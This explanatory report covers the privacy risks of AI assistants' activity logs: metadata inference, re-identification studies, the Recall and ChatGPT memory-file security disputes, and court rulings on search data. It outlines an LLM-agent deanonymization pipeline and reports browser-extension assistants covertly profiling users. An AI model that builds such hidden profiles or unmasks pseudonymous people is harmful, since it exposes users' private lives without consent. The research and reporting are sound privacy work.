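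Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell published a fuller study in 2016, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*. It had 823 participants, according to Sophos' *Basic phone logs can reveal intimate details study finds* (2016). Boing Boing (2016) quotes the researchers describing their data as "small and unrepresentative". This limits what the study can show about how often people make revealing calls, but one confirmed heart condition is enough to show that call records can reveal illness.

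*Machine Learning Against Terrorism* objects to what it calls the appeal to metadata because machine learning is good at finding sensitive patterns in metadata and because people apply the word too loosely. The second objection matters more for an activity log than for a phone bill. A phone number contains none of the conversation, but a search query is text the user wrote, and a file name often repeats the document's title. *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026) describes the same problem in data analysis. Its method tries to keep a table's data private by giving a language model only a description of the table, but that description includes sample values and, for a small table, may include an entire column.

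The claim is still partly right. Nobody could work out from the six invented entries how much the employer offered Khan, what the messages said or the week of pregnancy. Leaving out content protects details like these, but it does much less to hide what the user was dealing with.

### Inference by language models

A language model can draw conclusions from an unfamiliar log and state them in plain sentences, without special training. In earlier studies, Mayer and Mutchler had to identify thousands of telephone numbers, and Paparrizos and colleagues needed millions of search histories to train a model for one disease.

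Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that continuously observes what a person does, writes statements about them, and scores its confidence in each one. When new observations arrive, it looks up related statements and revises them. Eighteen people let it read their last 200 emails and judged 76% of a sample of its statements accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. Another five people let the system watch their screens for five days and judged 79% of its statements accurate. One statement that a participant marked as correct was that they were unhappy with their job.

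The study had only five participants, several of whom knew the researchers, and some statements were easy to get right, such as where someone worked. The system also read emails and screenshots as well as metadata, so its accuracy is a better guide to recorders that read on-screen text, as Computer History does, than to the invented recorder.

One of the paper's examples shows how a system can go from recording application switches to judging a user's character. The system recorded Shaikh moving between a writing program and YouTube, and wrote that the user "periodically views ice cream recipes while writing", with a confidence of 6 out of 10. After processing a message about ice cream recipes, sent during a meeting, it changed this to "regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raised its confidence to 10. Shaikh admits to being distracted, but the observations supported only the claim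 about viewing recipes, and "distracted" was the model's interpretation.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, could check accuracy more strictly because their participants had filled in a questionnaire about themselves. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model about 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians and asked it to infer six attributes. The table compares the model's answers with the better of two simple strategies based only on national statistics, either always guessing the most common answer or guessing at random in proportion to the population.

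| Attribute | Model correct | Simple guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 75% | 50% |
| Education | 45% | 27% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 21% |
| Party preference | 40% | 20% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 9% |

The model doubled the success rate for age and party, and its guesses about age were off by less than one bracket on average. It did slightly better on employment than assuming that everyone worked full time, and no better than a guess on exact income bracket. The researchers also tried newer models on 100 short sessions. Accuracy on gender rose from 60% with GPT-4o to 76% with GPT-5, but accuracy on income fell from 14% to 11%. A better model can pick up a signal that a weaker one misses, but only if it is in the data. A log that includes a banking site or a file called "payslip" would contain a much stronger signal about income than a set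 of advertisements.

Six people guessed gender from the same 100 sessions about as well as GPT-5, but did worse than the best models on education and employment. The model cost 223 times less than they did. Someone who wouldn't pay a person to read a stranger's log might therefore run a model on a million logs, even if many of its answers were wrong.

Commercial assistants were already making such inferences in 2025. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino et al., 2025) tested ten popular assistants that run as browser extensions. The researchers browsed in ways that revealed facts about an imaginary user, then asked each assistant questions to check whether it had profiled that user. In the search tests, four of the extensions (ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider) showed signs of profiling the user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests. Perplexity and TinaMind showed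 no strong signs of it, so an assistant can work without building such a profile. Many of these extensions also collected the text of pages, which is more than metadata.

Radway and colleagues tested their phone app on 465 people and report that it could often make accurate, invasive inferences about the participants and people they knew. Seeing the results changed what participants said they would share in future. Participants had agreed to share a calendar or some photos without thinking about what a model could infer from them.

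### When the inference is wrong

People can also infer too much from a log. One volunteer in the telephone study had a long early-morning call with her sister. Two days later she made several calls to the local branch of Planned Parenthood, a network of reproductive health clinics. She called again after two weeks and once more a month later. Mayer and Mutchler chose not to ask her about the calls. Sophos summarised the pattern as "Somebody's pregnant". MindBlog (2016) quotes a commentary on the study that lists "having an abortion" among the things that such records can establish. Planned Parenthood also provides contraception and tests for infections, so the calls don't prove that she was pregnant or had an abortion.

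Even a confirmed inference can change as people repeat it. The rifle shop in the 2014 report specialised in semi-automatic weapons. According to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*, the volunteer had bought an automatic rifle, which US law restricts far more tightly.

When a condition is rare, most warnings can be false even if the false-positive rate is very low. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer explained why in *Can search engine data predict pancreatic cancer?* (2017), a reply to the cancer study. Suppose that 100,000 people use a search engine and ten of them have undetected pancreatic cancer. A model that finds 10% of cases will flag one of the ten. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, it will flag about ten people without the disease, so about ten of its eleven warnings will be false.

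The study's own estimate was more favourable, with 52 correct warnings and 30 false ones. The estimates differ because the researchers used their strictest setting, which wrongly flags one person in 100,000, and because presumed patients made up about 35 in every 100,000 people in their data, where Gigerenzer assumed ten. Both calculations are sound, and comparing them shows how much the chance that a warning is correct depends on how common the condition is among the people observed. Likewise, to judge how likely it is that the user in the invented log is pregnant, one would need to know how many of the people who leave such a trail are pregnant and how many are HR officers, lawyers or worried friends, which can't be learned from the log.

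Other errors arise because not everything recorded on a device comes from its owner. Paparrizos and colleagues note that a single search history on a shared computer may belong to several people. In the email test by Shaikh and colleagues, the system inferred from a phishing message, with fairly high confidence, that the participant was interested in its topic.

People seem to mind such mistakes at least as much as they mind exposure. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users a total of 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. They were more often curious than upset. They became uncomfortable mainly when an inference was wrong or gave a distorted picture of them, or when it was right but they did not want the system to have it. They were much less willing to let advertisers and outside applications use the inferences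 than to let the chatbot's maker use them. People who avoid chatbots might have reacted more strongly.

The researchers recommend that a system keep its observations separate from its inferences and let the user trace each inference back to its evidence. In their example, the system observes that a woman asks for help with a sick note and mentions that she can still send a client some work that evening. It then infers, with 78% confidence, that she "may feel work pressure while sick." The memory file that MacStories printed did not separate observations from inferences.

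If the invented log belonged to the HR officer, a model might summarise it as "user is pregnant, has received a severance offer and is looking for a new job". A manager who read the summary might promote someone else. The officer would lose the promotion even though the summary was wrong, and she might never find out why. If she did find out, she could correct the mistake only by discussing her own health with her manager and revealing that the pregnant employee was Khan.

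## Can a log be traced to a person once names are removed?

A log can usually be traced to a person after names are removed if it covers more than a few days and someone has other information to compare it with. Suppose a company prepares the invented log that contains the severance offer for researchers by replacing the user's account name with a number and deleting "R_Khan" from the file name. The log still contains the clinic, the job site and the time of each visit, and over a few weeks it will add the user's bank, gym and children's school. Few other people would have the same combination, so someone who already knows part of it may recognise the user and learn the rest. Tracing a log to a person after names are removed is called re-identification.

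### The AOL release

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million search queries that about 657,000 of its American customers had typed over three months. Its research team released the file for academics to use. AOL had replaced each user name with a number, and the same number appeared beside all of a customer's searches.

Barbaro and Zeller (2006) describe in their New York Times article *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* how they found one of these customers. User 4417749 had searched for "landscapers in Lilburn, Ga", several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County, Georgia. With a town, a neighbourhood and a family name, the reporters needed little more than phone listings to reach Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow. When they read her some of the searches, she confirmed that they were hers and said,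 "My goodness, it's my whole personal life."

The reporters could find Arnold because one number linked her searches about a landscaper, her relatives and her subdivision. No single search identified her, since many people look for a landscaper in Lilburn. AOL could have given every search its own number, but that would have made the file far less useful for research. The pancreatic cancer study, for example, needed each person's searches kept together.

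Other customers' searches identified them more directly. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, some contained Social Security numbers, and many people search for their own names to find out what others write about them.

Arnold's log was also misleading. She had searched for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar" because she was looking up her friends' ailments. A reader who identified her but didn't speak to her could have concluded that she had all of these conditions herself.

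AOL took the file down within days and apologised, but people had already copied it. "There is not a whole lot we can do," its spokesman said of Arnold. The chief technology officer left, and the company fired the researcher who had released the data, along with the researcher's supervisor. AOL also promised to evaluate software that would keep data such as 16-digit card numbers out of research databases. Such software would not have hidden Arnold, because the searches that led to her contained only a place, a surname and a housing development. In May 2013 a federal court gave final approval to a settlement with cash payments of up to $5 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court OKs $7.3 Million Class Settlement With AOL* (2013). An equal split among the more than 650,000 customers would give each less than $8.

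### Unicity, with a small example

The AOL case proves that re-identification can happen, but not how often it would succeed. Researchers usually start by measuring unicity, the share of people in a dataset whom a given number of known data points singles out:

**U(k) = people singled out by k known points ÷ all people in the dataset**

Take four invented people whose logs contain only the names of the applications they use.

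| Person | Applications |
|---|---|
| Ana | Mail, Excel, Chess |
| Ben | Mail, Excel, Final Cut |
| Cleo | Mail, Excel, Zotero |
| Dev | Mail, Chess, Zotero |

Suppose an attacker knows two of the applications that Ana uses, so k is 2. If they are Mail and Excel, three logs match and the attacker learns little. If they are Excel and Chess, only Ana's log matches, and the attacker learns everything else in it.

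Unicity therefore depends on which points the attacker knows. Everyone in the table has at least one pair of applications that nobody else has, so an attacker who always knows the right pair singles out all four people, and U(2) is 4 ÷ 4, or 100%. An attacker who knows a random pair has a one in three chance of singling out each of Ana, Cleo and Dev, and a two in three chance for Ben, the only one who uses Final Cut. On average this attacker singles out 1.67 people, so U(2) is 1.67 ÷ 4, or about 42%.

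Some researchers count combinations instead of people. Five of the eight different pairs in the table occur in only one log, which gives a unicity of 63%. The same four logs can produce a unicity of 42%, 63% or 100%, so studies that seem to disagree may differ only in how they counted.

### Applications on a phone

Achara, Acs and Castelluccia (2015), in *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications*, used data from 54,893 Android users, collected over seven months in 2013 by an app that recorded which other apps were running. They left out system apps, which every phone has. The full list of apps was unique for 99% of users. Two apps were enough to single out a record about 75% of the time, and four apps about 95%.

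Twitter had begun to collect lists of the apps on its users' phones, and the researchers considered what could happen if it removed the users' names and shared the lists with an advertising company. The advertiser's code already runs inside some of the apps, so the advertiser knows part of each person's list. It could find the one record that matches and see the person's other apps. Replacing the app names with codes would not prevent this if the advertiser could work out the codes for the apps it knows.

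*Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (Sekara, Mones and Jonsson, 2018; later journal version, 2021) covered a much larger group, about 3.5 million people with phones from a single manufacturer, over the 12 months to January 2017. Four apps chosen at random from a person's list singled out only 21.8% of people. Choosing each person's four least popular apps instead raised the rate to 91.2%.

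The gap between 95% and 21.8% has two likely causes. Achara and colleagues counted combinations of apps, which gives more weight to rare ones, while Sekara and colleagues picked a person first and then some of that person's apps. Sekara and colleagues' dataset was also about 65 times larger, and two people are more likely to have the same apps in a larger group. They measured this effect by drawing smaller samples from their data.

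| People in the dataset | Singled out by 5 random apps | Singled out by their 5 least popular apps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 45.9% | 96.6% |
| 2 million | 37.3% | 94.2% |
| 3.5 million | 32.1% | 92.7% |

A larger dataset protects people considerably against an attacker who knows a random selection of their apps, but very little against one who knows the rare apps they use. The researchers extrapolate that five rare apps would still single out 75% to 80% of people in a dataset of 35 million, although they stress that this estimate is very uncertain. The higher figures also assume that the attacker knows which rare apps a person uses. Public download counts show only which apps are rare, but a colleague or former partner might know which ones the person uses.

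People were easier to single out in June, July and August, when identification using five random apps per person was 14.8% more effective. People on holiday used more travel, weather, sport and fitness apps and fewer education and business apps, so their app lists differed more from one another. A company that tests a log for anonymity using February data could therefore underestimate the risk in July.

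Neither study used data on when or for how long people used each app, which an activity log normally records. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of three groups of phone users, reports that even simple records of when people open apps can distinguish individuals, and warns that this is especially concerning for adolescents.

### Browsing histories

*Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace* (Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc, 2012) found that 69% of 368,284 browsing histories were unique, as were 97% of those with at least four detected sites. Browsers display links to visited pages in a different colour, and until browser makers fixed the flaw, a website could use this to test whether a visitor had been to a given address. The histories came from a site that demonstrated the problem by testing each visitor for more than 6,000 popular addresses. The visitors had chosen to take the test and were probably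 more technical than average.

Checking only which of the 50 most popular sites people had visited was enough to single out 42% of them. Even popular sites can identify someone because people visit different combinations of them, and there are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 sites from a list of 50. People's choices are far from random, so the number of likely combinations is much smaller, but it is still large.

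Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020) of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, repeated the work in *Replication* with complete histories from about 52,000 Firefox users who had agreed to take part. They recorded one week of browsing in the summer of 2019, paused for a week and recorded another. They kept only the domains, not the addresses of individual pages. The paper reports uniqueness of 99.65% for all domains and 95.31% for the 100 most visited. These are shares of the distinct histories, so a history that hundreds of people have in common counts only once. As shares of people, which is how unicity is defined above, the figures are roughly 98% and 67%.

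Most people can be unique in a dataset without being easy to find again, because tracking them also requires their browsing to stay recognisable. Bird and colleagues tested whether it does by matching each person's first week of browsing to the most similar second week. They measured similarity as the number of sites that appeared in both weeks divided by the number that appeared in either. For the 19,263 people who had visited more than 50 sites, the closest match was the right person less than 10% of the time when the comparison used the 100 most popular sites, and about half the time when it used the 10,000 most popular.

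People who browsed more were easier to match. Among those who had visited more than 150 sites, the rate rose to about 80%, although this test had a pool of only 1,766 people. Bird and colleagues found that the rate rose by roughly ten percentage points when the pool was ten times smaller, and they declined to predict the rate for millions of people.

Replacing each site with one of 281 categories, such as a type of shopping or news, protected people much better. The method then found the right person only 8.1% of the time among those with more than 50 sites, even though most category profiles were still unique. But the matching method was deliberately simple and ignored how often and when people visited each site. The researchers expect that a company using such details would do better.

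### From a history to a social media account

In *De-anonymizing Web Browsing Data with Social Networks*, Su, Shukla and colleagues (2017) matched browsing histories to public Twitter accounts. This can reveal a person's name, which matching two nameless weeks of browsing to each other cannot. People tend to click on links posted by the accounts they follow, so a history contains traces of its owner's Twitter feed, and few people follow exactly the same accounts.

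The attack begins with the links in a history that the person opened from Twitter. A program finds everyone who posted each link, and then those people's followers, who become the candidates. For each candidate it calculates q, the share of the links in the history that appeared in the candidate's feed, and estimates p, the share that would be in the feed by chance, given the size of the feed. It then chooses the candidate with the highest score:

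**score = q × ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))**

The formula gives a higher score to a feed that contains many of the links, but lowers the score if the feed is so large that it would contain many of them by chance. Suppose one candidate's feed contains 70% of the links, but the candidate follows so many accounts that chance alone would account for 10%. That candidate scores about 1.0. If another candidate's feed contains 60% of the links, but chance would account for only 0.1%, that candidate scores about 3.5 and ranks higher.

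The researchers recruited volunteers who donated up to 100 Twitter links from the previous 30 days of their browsing. Of the 374 volunteers who said whether the result was right, the program ranked 268 (72%) first among more than 300 million accounts. The search typically took less than a minute. Answers were more reliable when the first choice stood out clearly from the others. In the half of the histories where it stood out most, accuracy was 96%.

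The volunteers were unusually active on Twitter, and the program skipped histories with fewer than four useful links. Twitter also gave each posted link its own shortened address, which made matching easier. With the original addresses, accuracy fell to 49%. Twitter gave the researchers free access to a search service, which an attacker might not have. But an activity log that records pages in order would make one necessary step of the attack easier, because it would often show which links the person opened from Twitter.

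### What language models changed

The AOL attack needed two reporters, and the other attacks so far needed structured data, such as lists of apps or links. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do the reporters' work on ordinary text. They used posts and interview transcripts, not device logs.

In one experiment, researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses, but the summaries could still include details such as employers and interests. The researchers then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web and asked it to identify the person. The agent named 226 people correctly, or 67% of the total, and 25 wrongly,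 so 90% of its answers were right. For most of the rest, it declined to answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

At that price, running an agent on all 657,000 people in the AOL release would cost between about $0.7 million and $2.6 million. Lermen and colleagues argue that the models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that the important change is the lower cost. Pseudonymous users were once fairly safe because nobody would spend hours on each of them.

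For larger groups the researchers built a procedure with four steps.

1. A model extracts identifying details from each person's posts, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. The software converts these details into lists of numbers and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar.
3. A model reads the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The software ranks the answers by confidence, so that an attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

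The researchers tested the procedure by trying to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, it found 45.1% of the matches, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Most of the improvement came from the third step. Without it, recall (the share of matches found) was only 4.4%. Recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000, so a larger pool protected anonymity only slightly better. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, which suggests that stronger models will do better.

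More text made people much easier to match. In a test that matched Reddit users' two sets of posts by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for users with one film in common between the sets to 48.1% for those with ten or more.

These rates probably overstate how often the agent could identify people who are trying to hide. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts, so they may have been less careful about what they posted. The agent also identified nine of 33 scientists from interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publication. This test is more realistic, but the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the answers were right.

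It is unclear how far the results apply to activity logs. Posts contain opinions and life stories that people chose to write down, while a raw log is mostly clicks and window titles. A memory file is closer to what the researchers used, because it resembles the output of the first step. The memory file that MacStories printed gave the subject of an unpublished article, and once the article appeared, a web search for that subject could lead to the author.

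### When removing names matters

Even when unicity is high, to put a name to a log an attacker needs outside data about the same person, such as a phone book, a Twitter feed or a second browsing history. The match may still be wrong if the person the attacker is looking for is not in the dataset. In the four-person example, somebody outside the table could also use Excel and Chess, and an attacker looking for that person would wrongly match them to Ana.

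For many activity logs, the outside data needed to identify the person already exists at work. The edit history of a shared document, for example, usually records who changed it and when. A colleague could compare those times with the times in a nameless log and quickly find out whose log it is. None of these studies tested that attack, but it would need no special software.

The company that runs the assistant usually doesn't need to re-identify anyone, because it can connect a signed-in user's log to their account, and the account to an email address and perhaps a payment card. Someone who copies the log from the user's own computer will often find the account name in the file paths. Companies remove names, if at all, when they use or share the data outside the assistant service, for example to prepare training data, release a research dataset or sell browsing records. Re-identification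 also matters in a breach if the stolen logs contain only internal numbers and the thief did not get the list that connects those numbers to accounts.

A company that releases logs with the names removed can't take them back when methods of identifying people improve. Copies of the AOL file still circulate, and anyone who has one can now use a language model to try to identify the other 657,000 people in it.

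## Who can get hold of the log?

A user's own activity log still contains names, so someone who can reach it does not need to re-identify anyone. Those who may be able to read it include another program on the computer, a partner who knows the password, the company that runs the assistant, the police and the author of a malicious web page. Researchers have demonstrated some of these kinds of access on working products, but have so far only warned about others.

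### Other programs on the computer

On a desktop computer, a program can open most of the files its user can open. Infostealers, a type of malware, use this access to copy passwords and files and send them to criminals. Once an infostealer is running under the user's account, it doesn't have to break into anything the user has left unlocked.

The first version of Microsoft's Recall stored its log in an unencrypted database. In 2024 Alexander Hagenah, an executive director at the stock exchange operator SIX, released a program that copied screenshots and their text out of it. He summarized the situation as "nothing encrypted, no rocket science needed" (GeekWire, 2026). Microsoft postponed the release that June and promised, in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, that Recall would decrypt screenshots only when the user proved who they were.

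Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the redesign that followed. A security chip in the PC protects the keys to the encrypted snapshots. The PC decrypts them in an enclave, a walled-off part of memory that even an administrator's programs cannot read. To search the record, the user signs in with Windows Hello, which normally checks a face or fingerprint. The permission expires after a while, which Microsoft said restricts "attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along' with a user authentication". The company's own attack team spent months testing the design, and an outside firm reviewed it too.

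On 6 March 2026 Hagenah reported to Microsoft that malware could still take advantage of a user's sign-in. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, a program with no special privileges could then extract everything in Recall. The weakness arises when Recall passes decrypted images to the software that displays them, which runs outside the enclave. Hagenah did not break the encryption, and he calls the enclave itself "rock solid". He also found that, without any sign-in, a program could obtain screenshots and some metadata and could delete Recall's data, which might hamper an investigation after a break-in.

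Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, replying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 Recall tool exposes data risks* quotes David Weston, a Microsoft vice president for security, as saying that the access did not amount to "a bypass of a security boundary or unauthorized access to data". Microsoft also pointed to the time limit and its restrictions on repeated queries. Hagenah responded that his tool can get round the time limit, according to TechSpot.

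The 2024 document supports both sides. It classes the display software as "untrusted" and says that programs outside the enclave receive data after the user authorises it, so by Microsoft's definition nothing crossed a boundary. But it also says Recall protects against malware that waits for the user to sign in, and Hagenah's tool works that way. The second point matters more to users, because someone who reads that Recall keeps its snapshots in an encrypted vault will expect the vault to keep malware out, and it does so only until the user next opens it.

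Recall can give malware weeks or months of searchable past activity. Without it, an infostealer can capture the screen only from the day it arrives. This weakens a better argument for Microsoft's position, that a leak from Recall might add little because malware running under the user's account can already photograph the screen and open documents.

In CSO Online's *Microsoft's Windows Recall still allows silent data extraction* (2026), Hagenah calls targeted surveillance by this route "absolutely realistic". He accepts that the scale is smaller because Recall is optional and runs only on certain newer PCs. He suggests protecting the display software better in the short term, and eventually showing snapshots while keeping the decrypted images in protected memory. He says he published his tool so that security companies could learn to detect such attacks before criminals used them.

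The security researcher Kevin Beaumont ran his own test and reported on 11 March 2026 that an ordinary program could read the database. He added that it contains "all manner of fields that aren't publicly disclosed for tracking the user's activity". Microsoft's 2024 list of what Recall stores with each snapshot ends with "etc.", so it is not exhaustive. Beaumont's remark does not name the undisclosed fields, so it is hard to judge how serious the omission is.

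### Files with no lock

Reading the plain-text memory files of Computer History takes none of this effort, as OpenAI warns in its documentation. Full-disk encryption protects a Mac stolen while it is switched off, but once the user has logged in, macOS decrypts files for any program allowed to open them.

MacRumors' *ChatGPT Mac App Stored User Chats in Plain Text* (2024) describes how the developer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found OpenAI's Mac app saving conversations as readable text. He wrote a small program that displayed them, and OpenAI then updated the app. Two years later, OpenAI released memory files that were also in plain text, with a warning. Plain text lets users open the files and check what the model wrote about them, but OpenAI could offer that inside the app and still encrypt the files, as Microsoft does with snapshots.

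Kaspersky expects the files to contain no passwords or card numbers, but enough detail for a criminal to write a convincing, urgent email that appears to come from the victim's boss. Such an email could use the colleague's name, the document and the times in the file that MacStories published.

### Has anyone stolen a log?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal stealing an assistant's activity log from a real user's device. Researchers testing the software have given solid demonstrations that such theft is possible.

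GeekWire reported in April 2026 that malicious hackers had already written code to copy Recall's screenshots and send them to a remote server. The article does not name the malware or a victim, and it refers readers to a technical overview by Beaumont for the procedure, so it does not establish that a theft took place. The OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Computer History Feature Raises Privacy and Security Concerns* classifies Computer History as a hazard rather than an incident because no one had reported any harm. The OECD's software generated that label from coverage of the launch, so the label does not account for anything that has happened since.

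The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Victims of an infostealer seldom find out which files it took, and Beaumont's test triggered no alerts from security software. There have also been few logs to steal. GeekWire put the share of Windows 11 PCs able to run Recall below 10%, and OpenAI released Computer History only in August, to subscribers on its more expensive plans. Kaspersky, which sells security software for Macs, says Mac infostealers have multiplied over the past two years and that their makers quickly add new kinds of files to steal. An infostealer that copies a user's whole home folder would take the memory files even if its maker didn't know about them.

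### People who can use the device

A partner or relative who can unlock the computer can get hold of the log without malware. Recall requires a face or fingerprint when the user sets it up, but afterwards it also accepts a PIN, so that a broken sensor does not lock the owner out. Anyone who has watched the owner type the PIN may therefore be able to open the log. With Computer History, anyone at an unlocked Mac can open the timeline in ChatGPT's settings or open the files directly.

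The summaries make the search much easier. Without them, a suspicious partner would have to go through the browser history, messages and recent files separately and work out how they fit together. A memory file already lists the activity in order, with times and names. Kaspersky estimates that a nosy relative or colleague could read through someone's diary in five minutes, but that is only enough time for about two files of the length MacStories printed, not a full day's entries. Searching for one person's name takes seconds, though, and a jealous partner could ask the assistant about that person, as the MacStories reviewer did about a colleague.

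There is not yet a well-documented case of domestic misuse of an assistant's log, but there are cases involving similar records. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company behind SpyFone from the surveillance business. SpyFone sold apps that secretly recorded a phone's location, messages and web use for whoever had installed them. An abuser had to get hold of the phone and hide the app on it, but would have nothing to install or hide if the victim had already turned on an always-on assistant for work.

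An abuser who controls the computer could also turn the assistant on. Recall displays an icon while it saves snapshots, and Computer History has a pause button in the menu bar, but these help only someone who knows what they mean. Computer History also lets users clear the last ten minutes, hour or day, but a controlling partner who checks the timeline might notice the gap and ask about it.

Kaspersky advises people who live with a controlling relative to limit the feature or turn it off. Its other advice, such as requiring a password as soon as the screen locks, works better against a colleague passing an empty desk than against a partner who insists on knowing the password. On 20 October 2026 OpenAI introduced locked chats, which let users hide conversations behind a four-digit PIN. The release notes don't describe a similar lock for memory files, so a user could hide a conversation about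 leaving a partner while an unlocked file still lists the websites they visited to plan it.

The consultant Ed Gaile told Help Net Security that he would leave the feature off on a work computer if the user might ever have to defend the log "in a room". Employers raise separate questions because they may own the device and have legal duties towards the person using it.

### The company that runs the assistant

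A company that holds its customers' recordings has to keep its own staff from looking at them. In a 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, failed to do this, and that one employee watched thousands of videos of female customers in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled. The best protection is to hold nothing that staff could look at. Microsoft receives no snapshots from Recall. OpenAI says it discards the events after summarising them, but users cannot check this.

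Apple tries to restrict access by technical means. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* describes the company's Private Cloud Compute, a system for requests too demanding for the device. Apple says the system uses the data only to answer the request and that Apple itself cannot access it. This also limits how much of the user's history Apple can retain for personalisation, which is part of what an always-on assistant is meant to offer.

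Other companies have more use for the data. According to Axios, Meta may use what people tell its assistant to personalise content and advertisements across its services, but it does not use conversations about health, politics or religion for advertisements. Such an exclusion may not cover sensitive information that a model infers from other activity. In the invented log from earlier, the file name about severance and the visit to a job site are not about health, but they help a model to interpret the clinic's page. Axios also reports that Meta, Google and OpenAI are exploring advertising in their chatbots. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Axios that without strong protections "the incentive to monetize that knowledge will be hard to resist".

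In February 2024 the FTC accused the antivirus company Avast of collecting people's browsing histories through software that it advertised as a way to block tracking. Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold the data to more than 100 companies from 2014 to 2020. Avast said it removed identifying details first, but according to the FTC, some of the data still listed every page visited, with the exact time and a unique number for each browser. Similar numbers had been used to identify AOL customers in 2006.

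Avast paid $16.5 million and accepted a ban on selling browsing data for advertising. It disagreed with the allegations and pointed out that it had closed Jumpshot in January 2020. The case shows that a company can sell a detailed record of its customers' browsing for years while promising to protect them from tracking, and that customers have little chance of noticing. It is not evidence that makers of AI assistants sell logs.

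Instinct, an invitation-only assistant from the start-up Spear Street Technology, books travel, sorts email and does other errands. The concern is what the company's own terms allow. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* summarises an August 2026 report by the technology site TechCrunch that brought the terms to wide attention. The terms gave the company a permanent licence over material from its users, including for training AI models, and its software could capture the screen and what people typed. Captain Compliance's *Instinct's AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* quotes the words "perpetual and irrevocable" from screenshots testers shared, and lists publishing and distributing the material among the permitted uses.

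An online service needs a licence to store and copy what its customers give it, but it does not need a permanent licence, or one that covers publication, to book a table. Vellum, which makes a competing assistant, found that users could opt out of future training, but models already trained on their material would stay as they were. Data that Instinct received through Google's workplace services was exempt from training. The documents gave no such exemption for messaging apps, screen captures, audio or location, so an activity log had less protection than a Gmail inbox.

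The company could also keep using data after a user withdrew access. Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* quotes the terms as of 2 September 2026, under which Instinct "may still use the indexed Connected Service Input data" after a user disconnected an account, unless the user separately asked for its deletion. Norton sells a rival assistant too, but one case supports its reading. The podcaster Claire Vo disconnected Instinct from her Google account, and three hours later it sent her a summary of her email. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* notes that Instinct was using copies it had already made and that nobody has confirmed any further access to her account.

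Spear Street Technology did not answer TechCrunch before publication. According to Captain Compliance, it later told the Wall Street Journal that it took the security concerns seriously. Although one tester reported that the company had added a setting for deleting external data, this did not change the licence.

### Police and courts

Police can seize a computer and search it, which generally requires a warrant in the US, or they can demand data from the company that runs the service. One unusual kind of demand is the reverse keyword warrant, in which police give the company a search query, rather than a suspect's name, and ask who typed it.

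*Colorado v. Seymour* (2023) arose from a fire in Denver that killed five members of one family. Police had no suspects, so they got a warrant for the accounts that had searched Google for the house's address in the 15 days before the fire, which led them to a group of teenagers, including Gavin Seymour. The Colorado Supreme Court held that the state constitution protects the privacy of a person's search history and that copying it counts as a seizure. The court assumed the warrant was defective because police had no specific grounds to suspect Seymour when they asked for it, but it let prosecutors use the evidence since the officers had acted in good faith.

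Pennsylvania's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, decided on 16 December 2025. Police investigating a rape had asked Google who had looked up the victim's name or address, and found that someone had searched for the address shortly before the attack. Kim explains in *Pennsylvania Supreme Court (Opinion Announcing the Judgment of the Court)* that the lead opinion found no reasonable expectation of privacy in "general, unprotected" internet searches. It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people who voluntarily give information to a company lose constitutional protection for it. It reasoned that using the internet is voluntary in a way that using a mobile phone no longer is.

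That reasoning lacked majority support among the judges. In *Concurring Opinion*, Chief Justice Todd (2025) agreed only with the result. In *Dissenting Opinion*, Donohue (2025) rejected the claim that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy when they use Google's search engine.

Six months later the US Supreme Court weakened the argument from voluntary use. *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, concerned a geofence warrant, which police use to get a company's data on which phones were near a place at a given time. According to *SCOTUS Holds Execution of Geofence Warrant is a Search Under Fourth Amendment* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that police had conducted a search when they obtained Okello Chatrie's location data from Google. In 2018 the Court had protected days or months of location records held by phone networks. UNC School of Government's *Supreme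 Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the new ruling extended that protection to a few hours of data held by a technology company.

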